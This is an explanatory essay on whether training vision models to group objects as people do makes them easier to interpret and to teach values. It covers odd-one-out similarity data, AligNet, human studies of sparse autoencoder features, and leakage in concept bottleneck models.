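# Whether giving AI models human-like concepts would help us interpret them and teach them our values

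## What it means for a model's representations to be human-aligned

An AI model turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers. This list is the model's representation of the input, and what the model does next depends on it. Some researchers want to train models so that these representations group things roughly as people do, with animals near other animals and tools near other tools. They expect such models to be easier to understand from the inside and easier to teach what people care about. Critics doubt these benefits or worry about what the models would lose. Much of the experimental work so far uses pictures of everyday objects, because psychologists have collected millions of judgments about how people group them.

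### Representations, concepts and similarity

A representation is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) explains that vision models place two sheep close together in that space and a sheep and a cake far apart. The individual coordinates usually mean nothing to a person, and a human brain has no matching list of coordinates to compare them with. But we can compare a person's judgment of how similar a dog and a fish are with the distance between the model's points for them.

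A concept here means a way of grouping things as alike for some purpose, as people do with furniture. A model has a concept whenever it treats a set of inputs alike, even if no human word describes the set.

A similarity matrix, or kernel, is a table with one row and one column for every item, where each cell holds a system's similarity score for that pair of items. For a model, we can compute the score by multiplying its vectors for the two items coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The diagonal only compares each item with itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half, so *n* items give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 informative cells.

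People's representations are harder to measure, and researchers usually do it with odd-one-out judgments. A participant sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least with the other two. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, everyone picks the cake, and so do the models. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on background colour and texture. Each choice shows which two items the person grouped together. *From photos to sketches*, a study of how people and networks process drawings of objects, uses the standard measure of similarity between two items, which is the share of triplets containing both in which people picked the third item as the odd one out. If a dog and a fish appear together in 40 triplets and people pick the third picture in 30 of them, the similarity is 0.75.

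Experimenters can give a model the same test by finding the two pictures whose vectors are most similar and counting the third as the model's choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) scored existing networks by their odd-one-out accuracy, the share of triplets where the network's choice matches the human one. Random guessing gives an accuracy of one third.

### Putting a number on agreement

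Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same pairs of things as similar. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey across three fields, defines it more broadly as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, and lists many ways to compute it. A common method ranks the cells above the diagonal in each system's similarity matrix from least to most similar, then computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The result is 1 if both systems order the pairs identically, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other. Ranks are used because a human rating on a scale from 0 to 10 and a sum of products inside a network come in different units.

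A lizard, a sheep, a lettuce and a cake form six pairs. Suppose people and a model rank these pairs by similarity as follows, with 6 for the most similar (the ranks are invented).

| Pair | People | Model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| lizard and sheep | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| lizard and lettuce | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| sheep and cake | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| lettuce and cake | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| lizard and cake | 2 | 1 | 1 |
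| sheep and lettuce | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 12. With *n* = 6 pairs and no ties, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{72}{210} \approx 0.66$$

Despite a correlation of 0.66, which suggests decent agreement, the model scores only 25% on the odd-one-out test, worse than guessing. Four items make four triplets, and the model agrees with people on only one (lizard, sheep, cake, where both reject the cake). In the other three, the model pairs the lettuce with the lizard or the sheep, while people would pair the two animals or the two foods. Four items are far too few for a real study, but the two scores can diverge in larger studies too, because the correlation uses the whole ordering of similarities and the odd-one-out test uses only the closest pair in each triplet. A claim that a model is "human-aligned" therefore means little unless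 one knows which score it is based on.

The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues gives a starker example, in which one hypothetical system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another has the proportions swapped. The two systems look identical under a regression from one to the other, since both contain the same information, but very different when their similarity matrices are compared.

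A single score also doesn't show why two systems agree. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of properties that would predict 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices, and the smallest set that would predict 20 million choices simulated from VGG-16, an image classifier. They needed 68 properties for people and 70 for the network. Raters judged that most of the properties that predicted human choices were about meaning (what kind of thing an object is), while many of the network's were about appearance or mixed the two. So the network could make some of the same choices as people for different reasons.

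### How AligNet makes a model agree with people

To increase alignment, researchers have to change the model. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed attempt so far, AligNet, by a group mostly at Google DeepMind and several German institutes. The group started with too little data. The human choices come from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 object concepts (described in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*). Although 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices, the choices were about very few pictures. Lampinen and Greff report that a powerful vision model trained directly on them soon memorises the pictures and forgets much of what it knew.

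The team therefore worked in three steps.

They began with SigLIP, a model that had learned from images paired with text, and froze it. On top they put a small adapter, which replaces each vector *x* with *Wx* + *b*, where *W* is a square table of learned numbers and *b* a learned shift. Training adjusts *W* and *b* so that the new vectors predict the human choices. For a triplet *i*, *j*, *k*, the predicted probability that people pair *i* with *j* is

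$$\frac{\exp(S_{ij})}{\exp(S_{ij})+\exp(S_{ik})+\exp(S_{jk})}$$

where *S* is the similarity after the adapter has done its work. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training target is also a set of probabilities, which a statistical model of the human data supplies, so the adapter learns where people are unsure as well as what they choose. A penalty keeps *W* close to a plain rescaling and so protects the fine distinctions SigLIP already made. The result is the teacher.

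The team then used the teacher in place of human participants. They sorted about 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, into 500 clusters according to the teacher's vectors. They then drew triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for ten million triplets. These machine-generated results make up the AligNet dataset.

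In the last step, other vision models (the students) trained on the ten million triplets until their probabilities came close to the teacher's. This time all of a student's weights could change, though another penalty discouraged large changes.

The adapter raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on held-out THINGS triplets from 44.24% to 61.7%. Because people disagree with one another, the team puts the maximum attainable accuracy at 66.67%, so the adapter closed just over three quarters of the gap to that maximum. The students' accuracy on the same test rose by 21% to 74% relative to their starting scores.

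The team also collected a new set of judgments, Levels, from 473 people. It is more telling because it separates coarse-grained alignment, meaning agreement about broad categories, from fine-grained alignment, meaning agreement about small differences within a category. On coarse triplets, the original models matched the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. On fine triplets, most of the original models scored 46% to 58% (one reached 63%), and the retrained ones 59% to 63%. Retraining therefore mainly changed the large-scale layout of the representations. For example, one of the original classifiers placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour and texture, and retraining moved them in among the animals.

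The coarse scores exceed the figure for agreement between people, 62%, but this doesn't show that the models match human judgment better than people do. The test compares a model with the majority choice of five participants, which is less affected by the individual quirks that lower any one person's score. A fairer sign of success is that the retrained models tended to be more uncertain on triplets that people took longer to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation between model uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

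Levels tests the gains on new people and new triplets, but its pictures come from ImageNet, as the training triplets did. Agreement also rose on older datasets from other laboratories, in one case by a factor of 14 in Spearman correlation. That increase is less impressive than it looks, because no correlation can exceed 1 and so the starting value must have been at most about 0.07. The team expects similar gaps in how language models organise words, but AligNet covers only pictures.

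Besides retraining a model, designers can build in units that stand for named human concepts, such as "wing colour", and make the model reach its answers through them. They can also choose the existing model that already agrees best with people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) offers grounds for such a choice by comparing six vision models.

### People do not have one similarity matrix

People judge similarity differently depending on the basis for comparison, so human similarity is not the fixed target assumed so far. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 695 students judge triplets from the same 190 objects. Some judged by appearance, some by use, and some by where the objects are found, and the team built a separate matrix for each question. One example in their instructions is a parrot,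 a chick and a tractor. The tractor is the odd one out when grouping by kind, but the parrot is when grouping by setting, because chicks and tractors both belong on a farm.

People's similarity judgments can change even when the question stays the same. *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) used data in which people compared pictures with another picture in view. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. With a deer in view, people pick the canoe, since the dog and the horse pulling the cart are both animals. Letting the context picture reweight the dimensions along which a model compares the other three improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version without context. Accuracy also improved in models already aligned with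 AligNet, so AligNet had not captured everything predictable in human judgment.

Born and colleagues cite the philosopher Nelson Goodman for the view that similarity has no single definition. They also cite the psychologist Amos Tversky for evidence that people's similarity judgments depend on context and are sometimes asymmetric, so that people judge A to be more like B than B is like A. A symmetric similarity matrix cannot represent this. Word meanings also differ between languages. The 2023 survey reports a comparison of 1,010 word meanings across 41 languages, in which words for numbers and kinship aligned well, while words for natural kinds and common actions aligned much less.

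Mahner and colleagues argue that because the third item keeps changing, odd-one-out data capture what makes two objects alike across many contexts. Averaging across contexts seems reasonable for recognising objects. It is less clear that the average would help a model judge, say, whether two promises are alike in the way that matters morally, because nobody asked the participants that question.

### Three hoped-for benefits and two objections

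Human-aligned representations might make a model easier to interpret and easier to teach our values. These hopes depend on different mechanisms, though people often treat them as one. The first concerns the model's features, which are directions in its activity that each respond to one kind of thing in the input. If a model groups inputs as people do, more of its features should correspond to something a person can recognise and name.

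Another hope is that human-aligned representations would make ontology identification easier. A system's ontology is the set of things and variables it uses to model the world, and ontology identification means finding what in a machine's ontology corresponds to a given human concept. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents a person as being in danger has to locate the concept of danger among millions of numbers. That should be easier if the model's concept covers about the same cases as people's.

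Value learning means inferring what people want or approve of from their judgments or behaviour. Human-like representations are expected to reduce the number of judgments a model needs, because if it already treats two actions as alike when people do, a judgment about the first is also evidence about the second. Muttenthaler and colleagues are cautious about this in their survey, suggesting that human-like structure might at the very least prepare a model for more targeted interventions.

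One objection is that a model with human-aligned representations may still compute in an alien way. A similarity matrix records which inputs a model treats as alike, but doesn't show how the model arrived at those similarities or what it does with them. Another objection is that human concepts may limit what a model can do by crowding out distinctions that people never draw but that are useful for a task. However, AligNet's student models did better on most of the image tasks tested, though the AligNet paper also warns that human judgment is full of flaws and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

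Any of these five claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence. A model might learn people's values from a handful of judgments even though people can't interpret its internal representations. It might have features that anyone can name but combine them in a way no person would. If human concepts do limit capability, that drawback doesn't settle whether their benefits are real. Researchers have not always provided separate evidence for each claim. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) criticized many studies for pursuing closer alignment based on little more than the intuition that it would make models perform better.

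## Whether human-like organisation makes a model's features easier to interpret

Interpreting a feature means finding a description in ordinary words that predicts when the feature fires, or becomes strongly active. "Dogs' ears" is a good interpretation if the feature fires on new pictures of dogs' ears and on little else. Such descriptions should be easier to find in a model that groups things as people do, because people probably already have a word or short phrase for those groups. If a feature fires on lizards, lettuces and limes but not on frogs or green cars, an observer can list the cases seen so far and still be unable to predict what else it will fire on.

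This argument has a gap, because alignment scores compare similarity matrices and many different sets of features give the same matrix. Suppose a model has two units, one for animals and one for food, and represents a picture of a dog as (1, 0), a cake as (0, 1) and a roast chicken as (1, 1). Rotating all three vectors by 45 degrees changes the dog to (0.71, 0.71), the cake to (−0.71, 0.71) and the roast chicken to (0, 1.41). The dot product of any two vectors stays the same, and so do the similarity matrix and any alignment score computed from it. But the second unit is now active for all three pictures, while the first is positive for the dog, negative for the cake and zero for the chicken. Someone inspecting the units one at a time would find the first version easy to interpret and the second very hard. Human-like similarities can only help if we also have a way of finding the directions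 that correspond to concepts such as "animal" and "food".

### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

Units in real networks often look like those of the rotated model, responding to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network has more things to represent than it has units, so it spreads each of them over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this. It turns the model's vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activities, sets all but a few of them to zero, and rebuilds *x* from the rest:

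$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the directions until the rebuilt vectors are close to the originals. Since only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will stand for one recurring thing.

Researchers developed the method on language models and then applied it to vision models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes its use there to find object parts, textures and attributes. Sparsity doesn't guarantee that people will understand the resulting features, and according to the same paper, most evaluations rely on selected examples or on structural measures that don't test whether a feature means anything. The paper instead compares features with concepts that people have annotated in the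 images. This bases the test on human judgment, but a feature can be understandable even if it matches nothing on the annotators' list.

Automatic measures of interpretability are a poor substitute for asking people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared the established interpretability metrics for vision autoencoders with a score it had validated in a user study. The metrics did not correlate with that score or with one another.

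### Earlier tests with people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a large test of this kind on single units, before sparse autoencoders were common in vision. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new pictures activated it more. The team collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. With photographs as the examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine.

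The team had hoped the newer models would be easier to interpret, for a reason similar to the argument above. Models trained on more pictures make decisions more like people's, so they might also rely on more human-like features. But when the team plotted interpretability against a benchmark of human-like decisions, the more human-like models were no easier to interpret. This counts against the simplest form of the idea. It doesn't settle the matter for representational alignment, because the benchmark compares a model's answers with people's and doesn't measure how the model groups its inputs.

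Participants also understood the units less well than the 80% suggests. In the easy version, the two new pictures came from the extremes of a unit's activity. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew them from the 99th percentile instead, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic example images it fell almost to chance. So participants had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme cases, which takes much less understanding than predicting when it fires.

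Another weakness of the task is that participants can sometimes answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weak examples are full of corn, for instance, they can simply reject the new picture that shows corn. Julien Colin and colleagues checked for this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strong examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, the level expected from guessing, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, two of the models from the 2023 study. ResNet-50 had outscored ViT-B/32 by 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 is ahead when each model's baseline is subtracted from its score.

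### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin's team therefore designed two tasks that had no wrong picture to eliminate. They used these tasks to compare six vision transformers, which are models that cut a picture into patches and represent each patch as a vector. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models, which learned to name the category shown in labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained for general use and about the size of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with text.

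For each model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, allowing 38 active features per patch out of 7,680 (3,840 for ViT-S). They then took one picture from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes and chose the three features that contributed most to a classifier's answer on that picture. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model, close to 6,000 in all. The team selected features this way so that people would judge ones the models rely on, since a random sample would have included many of little importance.

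In both tasks, participants saw the same three kinds of evidence about a feature: a synthetic image that strongly activates it, nine photographs that also strongly activate it, and a heatmap of where the feature fires in each photograph. About 440 people took part, and the team analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed its quality checks.

In the first task, which measures *localizability*, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where the feature should fire. The score depends on the heatmap of that photograph. Let *p* be the share of its pixels with a value no higher than the one at the click, and let *p*_μ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then

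$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a spot of exactly average activity scores 0.5 for any feature in any model, and the team treats this score as chance level. If the average activity is higher than that of 70% of the pixels, a click on a spot more active than 85% of the pixels scores 0.75, and a click on a spot more active than 35% scores 0.25.

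Random clicks spread evenly over the picture would score 0.75 − 0.5*p*_μ on average, which is 0.40 in this example and slightly different from the baseline. When a feature fires in one small spot, a few very bright pixels pull the average brightness above that of most other pixels, so *p*_μ is high and random clicks score lower. The baseline is therefore a little harsh on such features. As described below, people understood these features best, and a lenient baseline can't be the reason.

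The second task measures *semanticity*. Participants describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The team scores the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. *Plausibility* is how well a description matches the image regions where the feature fires most, measured with CLIP, a model that compares text with images. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. *Agreement* is how close in meaning different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

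| Model | Localizability (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat every foundation model on the first three measures. The team suggests this may be because foundation models develop useful features that people lack. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that model.

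ViT-B's first place is fairly secure, but some of the other rankings are not. When the team scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B still led with 73.8, but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) were close behind, and ViT-S fell below both with 69.2. Using CLIP to score descriptions of its own features is also somewhat circular. ViT-B stayed ahead of the foundation models with all six other scoring models, but with one of them, BLIP, CLIP dropped from the best foundation model to the second worst.

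The autoencoders could also have distorted the results. Their reconstructions captured between 71% and 90% of the variation in the models' activity, so the study covers most of what each model represents. When the team trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start, only about half the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a counterpart in the new set, compared with 84% for DINOv2. But restricting the analysis to features with a counterpart changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points, so the comparison between models doesn't seem to depend on which features the autoencoder found.

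### What went with interpretability

The team then looked for properties that rise and fall with these scores across the six models. Two of them need explaining. *Locality* is how concentrated a feature's activity is within a picture. For a heatmap **x** of *n* pixels, the team computed

$$H(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_1 / \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where the two norms are the sum of the values and the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the heatmap (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1. The other property is human alignment, which the team split into coarse-grained alignment, fine-grained alignment and whether model and people rely on the same regions of a picture. The table gives Spearman correlations, with an asterisk where the reported *p*-value is below 0.05.

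| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of activity | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Coarse-grained alignment, THINGS | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Coarse-grained alignment, Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine-grained alignment, Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine-grained alignment, NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
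| ImageNet classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

This is roughly what the mechanism predicts. People mostly describe features with names for kinds of thing, so a model whose large-scale layout follows those kinds should have more features that fit a name. Knowing which of two butterflies looks more like a third doesn't help much to make features fit a name. Focusing on the same part of a picture as a person doesn't either, since a model can focus on a dog's head and represent something there that nobody has a word for.

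Locality has a simpler explanation. A feature that fires on one small region shows the observer what to look at, while one that fires all over the picture leaves them to guess what the regions have in common. DINOv3 fits this account, since its training explicitly encourages local features and its localizability is almost nine points higher than DINOv2's.

### How much six models can show

Each of these correlations rests on only six models. The reported *p*-value for coarse-grained alignment and localizability is 0.036, which matches the standard approximation for a correlation of 0.84 among six items, but that approximation is unreliable for samples this small. Six models can be ranked in 720 different orders. If there are no ties, 42 of those orders (5.8%) correlate with a given ranking at 0.83 or more, positively or negatively. Ties would change the count slightly, but the result is close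 to the usual threshold for significance and may not meet it.

The table also contains 27 correlations. If we correct for this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by 27, only the correlation between locality and plausibility stays significant. That correction is too strict here, because the three interpretability measures rise and fall together and so don't give three separate chances of a fluke. Still, no single significant correlation deserves much weight. The evidence for coarse-grained alignment is that all six of its correlations are clearly positive, including the non-significant ones on Levels.

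The small number of models also undermines the negative findings. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* concludes that interpretability is unrelated to performance, yet the correlation between segmentation and plausibility is −0.77, close in size to the correlations that the paper treats as real. Six models are too few to distinguish a strong relation from none.

Locality and coarse-grained alignment may also reflect the same underlying property. The team acknowledges that they could vary together across architectures, and with only six models, no one can hold one fixed while changing the other. If locality alone makes features interpretable, then making a model's similarity judgments more human wouldn't make its features easier to interpret unless it also made them more local. The evidence for locality is also mixed. A second measure, based on how well the heatmaps compress, reached significance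 only for agreement. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between concentrated activity and interpretability across individual units. Both findings can be true, since one compares averages for whole models and the other compares units, but in that case locality may be a marker of some other difference between the models.

The comparison also favours the supervised models. They learned to sort ImageNet photographs into categories that people had named, and the study took its pictures from ImageNet and chose features by their importance for ImageNet classification. We should expect such a model to have features that match nameable categories on those pictures. Training on human labels could produce both the coarse-grained alignment and the interpretable features. If so, the correlation is real but is weak evidence of what would happen if one raised alignment by other means or tested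 the features on medical scans.

To answer this question, researchers would need to make a model more human-aligned, then show its features from before and after the change to people who don't know which are which. Colin's team doesn't run this test, though it recommends training on human odd-one-out judgments as a promising next step. No later study seems to have run it either.

### Raising alignment on purpose

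The closest thing to such an experiment comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, a follow-up to the earlier comparison of VGG-16 with people. They wanted to know which properties different vision models have in common. For each of 162 models they computed a similarity matrix *S* over 22,248 photographs of objects, and then looked for a table *W* with 50 columns and no negative numbers such that

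$$S \approx W W^{\top}$$

Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it. A food dimension has high values for dumplings and salads and low values for hammers. Two photographs count as similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. Because the dimensions come from the similarity matrix, rotating the model's vectors doesn't change them, which avoids the problem with the dog and the cake. However, a dimension may not match any single direction in the model's activity, so it isn't a feature in the sense used so far.

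To compare two models, the team paired their dimensions one to one to maximise the total match. The match *s* between two dimensions is the squared cosine between their columns. To correct for chance, the team shuffled the photographs 1,000 times, took the 95th percentile *a* of the resulting matches, and replaced *s* with (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), or with zero if that was negative. A match of 0.5 with a chance level *a* of 0.1 becomes 0.44. A dimension's *universality* is its average corrected match across all the other models, and a model's universality is the average over its 50 dimensions.

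A universality of 0.25 could come from a loose match with every other model or a close match with a few, so it doesn't mean that models share a quarter of their dimensions. Individual dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Even repeating the procedure on the same model gives a typical match of 0.84, which is short of perfect agreement.

The team then compared nine models with versions retrained using AligNet, Muttenthaler and colleagues' method of training on simulated human judgments. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of 0.011 to 0.100. Accuracy on human odd-one-out choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. This is unsurprising because AligNet's teacher learned from choices about the same collection of objects. The retrained models also better predicted the activity of neurons in the part of the macaque brain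 that handles object recognition (the average correlation rose from 0.352 to 0.404), which is a more independent test.

Making a model more human-aligned makes its dimensions more like those of other models. Whether this helps people interpret the model depends on whether they understand shared dimensions better, and there is good but limited evidence that they do. The team chose 1,059 representative dimensions and showed raters the top 64 photographs for each. Raters judged whether the photographs shared a kind of object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. Most raters chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, raters saw a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance. The pattern held when the team repeated the ratings at three earlier depths in the networks.

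But the sorting task never required raters to say what the concept was, and nobody checked whether they could pick out new photographs that belonged to the dimension. The DINOv2 results are a reason for caution, since participants felt most confident about that model but located its features badly. Three language models also wrote descriptions of the same dimensions, but the team used these to score how semantic or visual each dimension was and didn't test them as predictions.

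One of the team's checks comes closer to interpretation as defined here. Mahner and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each kind of object belongs to a dimension from a numerical encoding of its name, testing only on kinds of object they had left out when fitting the prediction. The predictions were more accurate for more universal dimensions, with a correlation of 0.62 between accuracy and universality. When they used simple visual statistics such as colour and contrast instead, accuracy was unrelated to universality. The meaning of an object's name therefore helps predict how strongly the object belongs to a shared dimension. However, these predictions come from a formula over hundreds of numbers, not from a phrase that a person could write down and use.

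Evidence for the last link is also missing, because the ratings cover dimensions from the original 162 models and the team reports none for the models retrained with AligNet. Raters might plausibly find the retrained models' dimensions easier to interpret, because retraining mainly changes how models organise broad categories, the most universal dimensions are the ones most closely tied to object categories, and coarse-grained alignment is the kind that was associated with better clicks and descriptions in Colin's study. But an increase of 0.055 is modest on a scale where the best dimensions reach 0.54, and dimensions could become more alike across models without people noticing any difference.

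Even if the link holds, much of a model would remain hard to interpret. Mahner's team removed dimensions one at a time and found that losing a universal one did no more damage to the reconstructed similarity matrix than losing one specific to a single model. The dimensions that raters understood least account for as much of a model's similarity structure as the ones they understood.

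## Building named human concepts into a model, and what leaks through them

Training a model to group things as people do doesn't determine which of its features, if any, will match a word. Designers can instead choose the words first and train one unit for each. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its standard form.

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, turns the input *x* into a list of numbers, one for each named concept. The second, *f*, computes the answer from that list alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this design on two tasks. For grading knee arthritis from x-rays, the list had ten entries, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. For identifying 200 species of bird in photographs, it had 112 yes-or-no entries for features such as wing colour and beak shape.

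### Training the two parts and correcting a concept

Each training example *i* comes with an answer *y*ᵢ and a label *c*ᵢⱼ for every concept *j*. Developers can train both parts together by minimising a joint loss:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

*L*_Y measures the error in the answer, *L*_C measures the error in one concept, and λ sets the weight given to the concept errors. If λ is zero, the concept labels have no effect and the result is an ordinary network.

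Developers can also train in stages. They fit *g* to the concept labels, freeze it, and then fit *f* to the values that *g* produces:

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

With independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels instead, and receives *g*'s estimates only when the finished model is in use.

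Since *f* depends only on the list, a person can change the answer by changing an entry. Suppose *f* computes the arthritis grade as 0.6 times the narrowing score plus 0.4 times the bone spur score (the weights are invented), and *g* outputs 2 for both, so the grade is 2.0. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the grade becomes 1.2. The team simulated such corrections by filling in true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, for grades from 0 to 3.

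Without corrections, the models had these errors:

| Model | X-ray grading (root-mean-square error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, trained in stages | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on x-rays, probably because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade. On birds it added 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points of error, but it made the models less dependent on backgrounds. When the team pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing, the ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

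Joint training gave the most accurate bird bottleneck, but filling in true concept values did not improve that model's answers. A version in which *f* received probabilities instead of unbounded scores did benefit from corrections, but its error beforehand was 22.4%. A joint x-ray model with λ at only 0.01 became slightly worse when the team corrected its concepts. Koh and colleagues attributed this to concept values that matched the true concepts poorly, and suspected that their rough method of setting the bird scores contributed to the problem in the bird model. Later work pointed to leakage, in which a labelled unit carries information about the answer that isn't part of the labelled concept.

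### How a labelled unit can carry something else

Suppose two bird species both have black wings. A "black wings" unit outputs 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other, and the classifier splits them at 0.85. Someone reading the unit sees "black wings" for both, with slightly less confidence for one. But the classifier tells the species apart by the gap between the two values, which doesn't reflect any difference in wing colour. If the reader corrects both values to 1.0, the true value, both birds get the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

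Joint training rewards this behaviour. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 have losses of 0.105 and 0.223, or 0.164 on average. Outputs of 1.0 for both would reduce this concept loss to zero, but the classifier could then only guess between the species, with a loss of 0.693 per bird. With the gap, the classifier's loss can fall almost to zero. The gap therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above 0.693/0.164, or about 4.2. Raising λ is only a partial defence, because a smaller gap adds less concept loss. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.98 have an average loss of 0.015, so λ would have to exceed about 46 to remove the advantage, as long as the classifier can learn such a sharp cut-off.

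Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by shrinking the x-ray bottleneck to a single unit and training a separate model for each of the ten concepts. A predictor given only the true value of one concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. So a unit labelled with one clinical sign carried almost everything the model could extract about the severity of the disease. Models trained in stages leaked much less, with errors from 0.56 to 0.76.

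The team also mapped which pixels influenced each unit in the bird models. The "wing pattern" unit responded to the whole bird, and the "leg colour" unit did not respond to the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that such maps may not suit these models. The labels are another likely cause of these mismatches, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels in this dataset. A model that recognises the species from its head can therefore get the leg colour right without using the legs.

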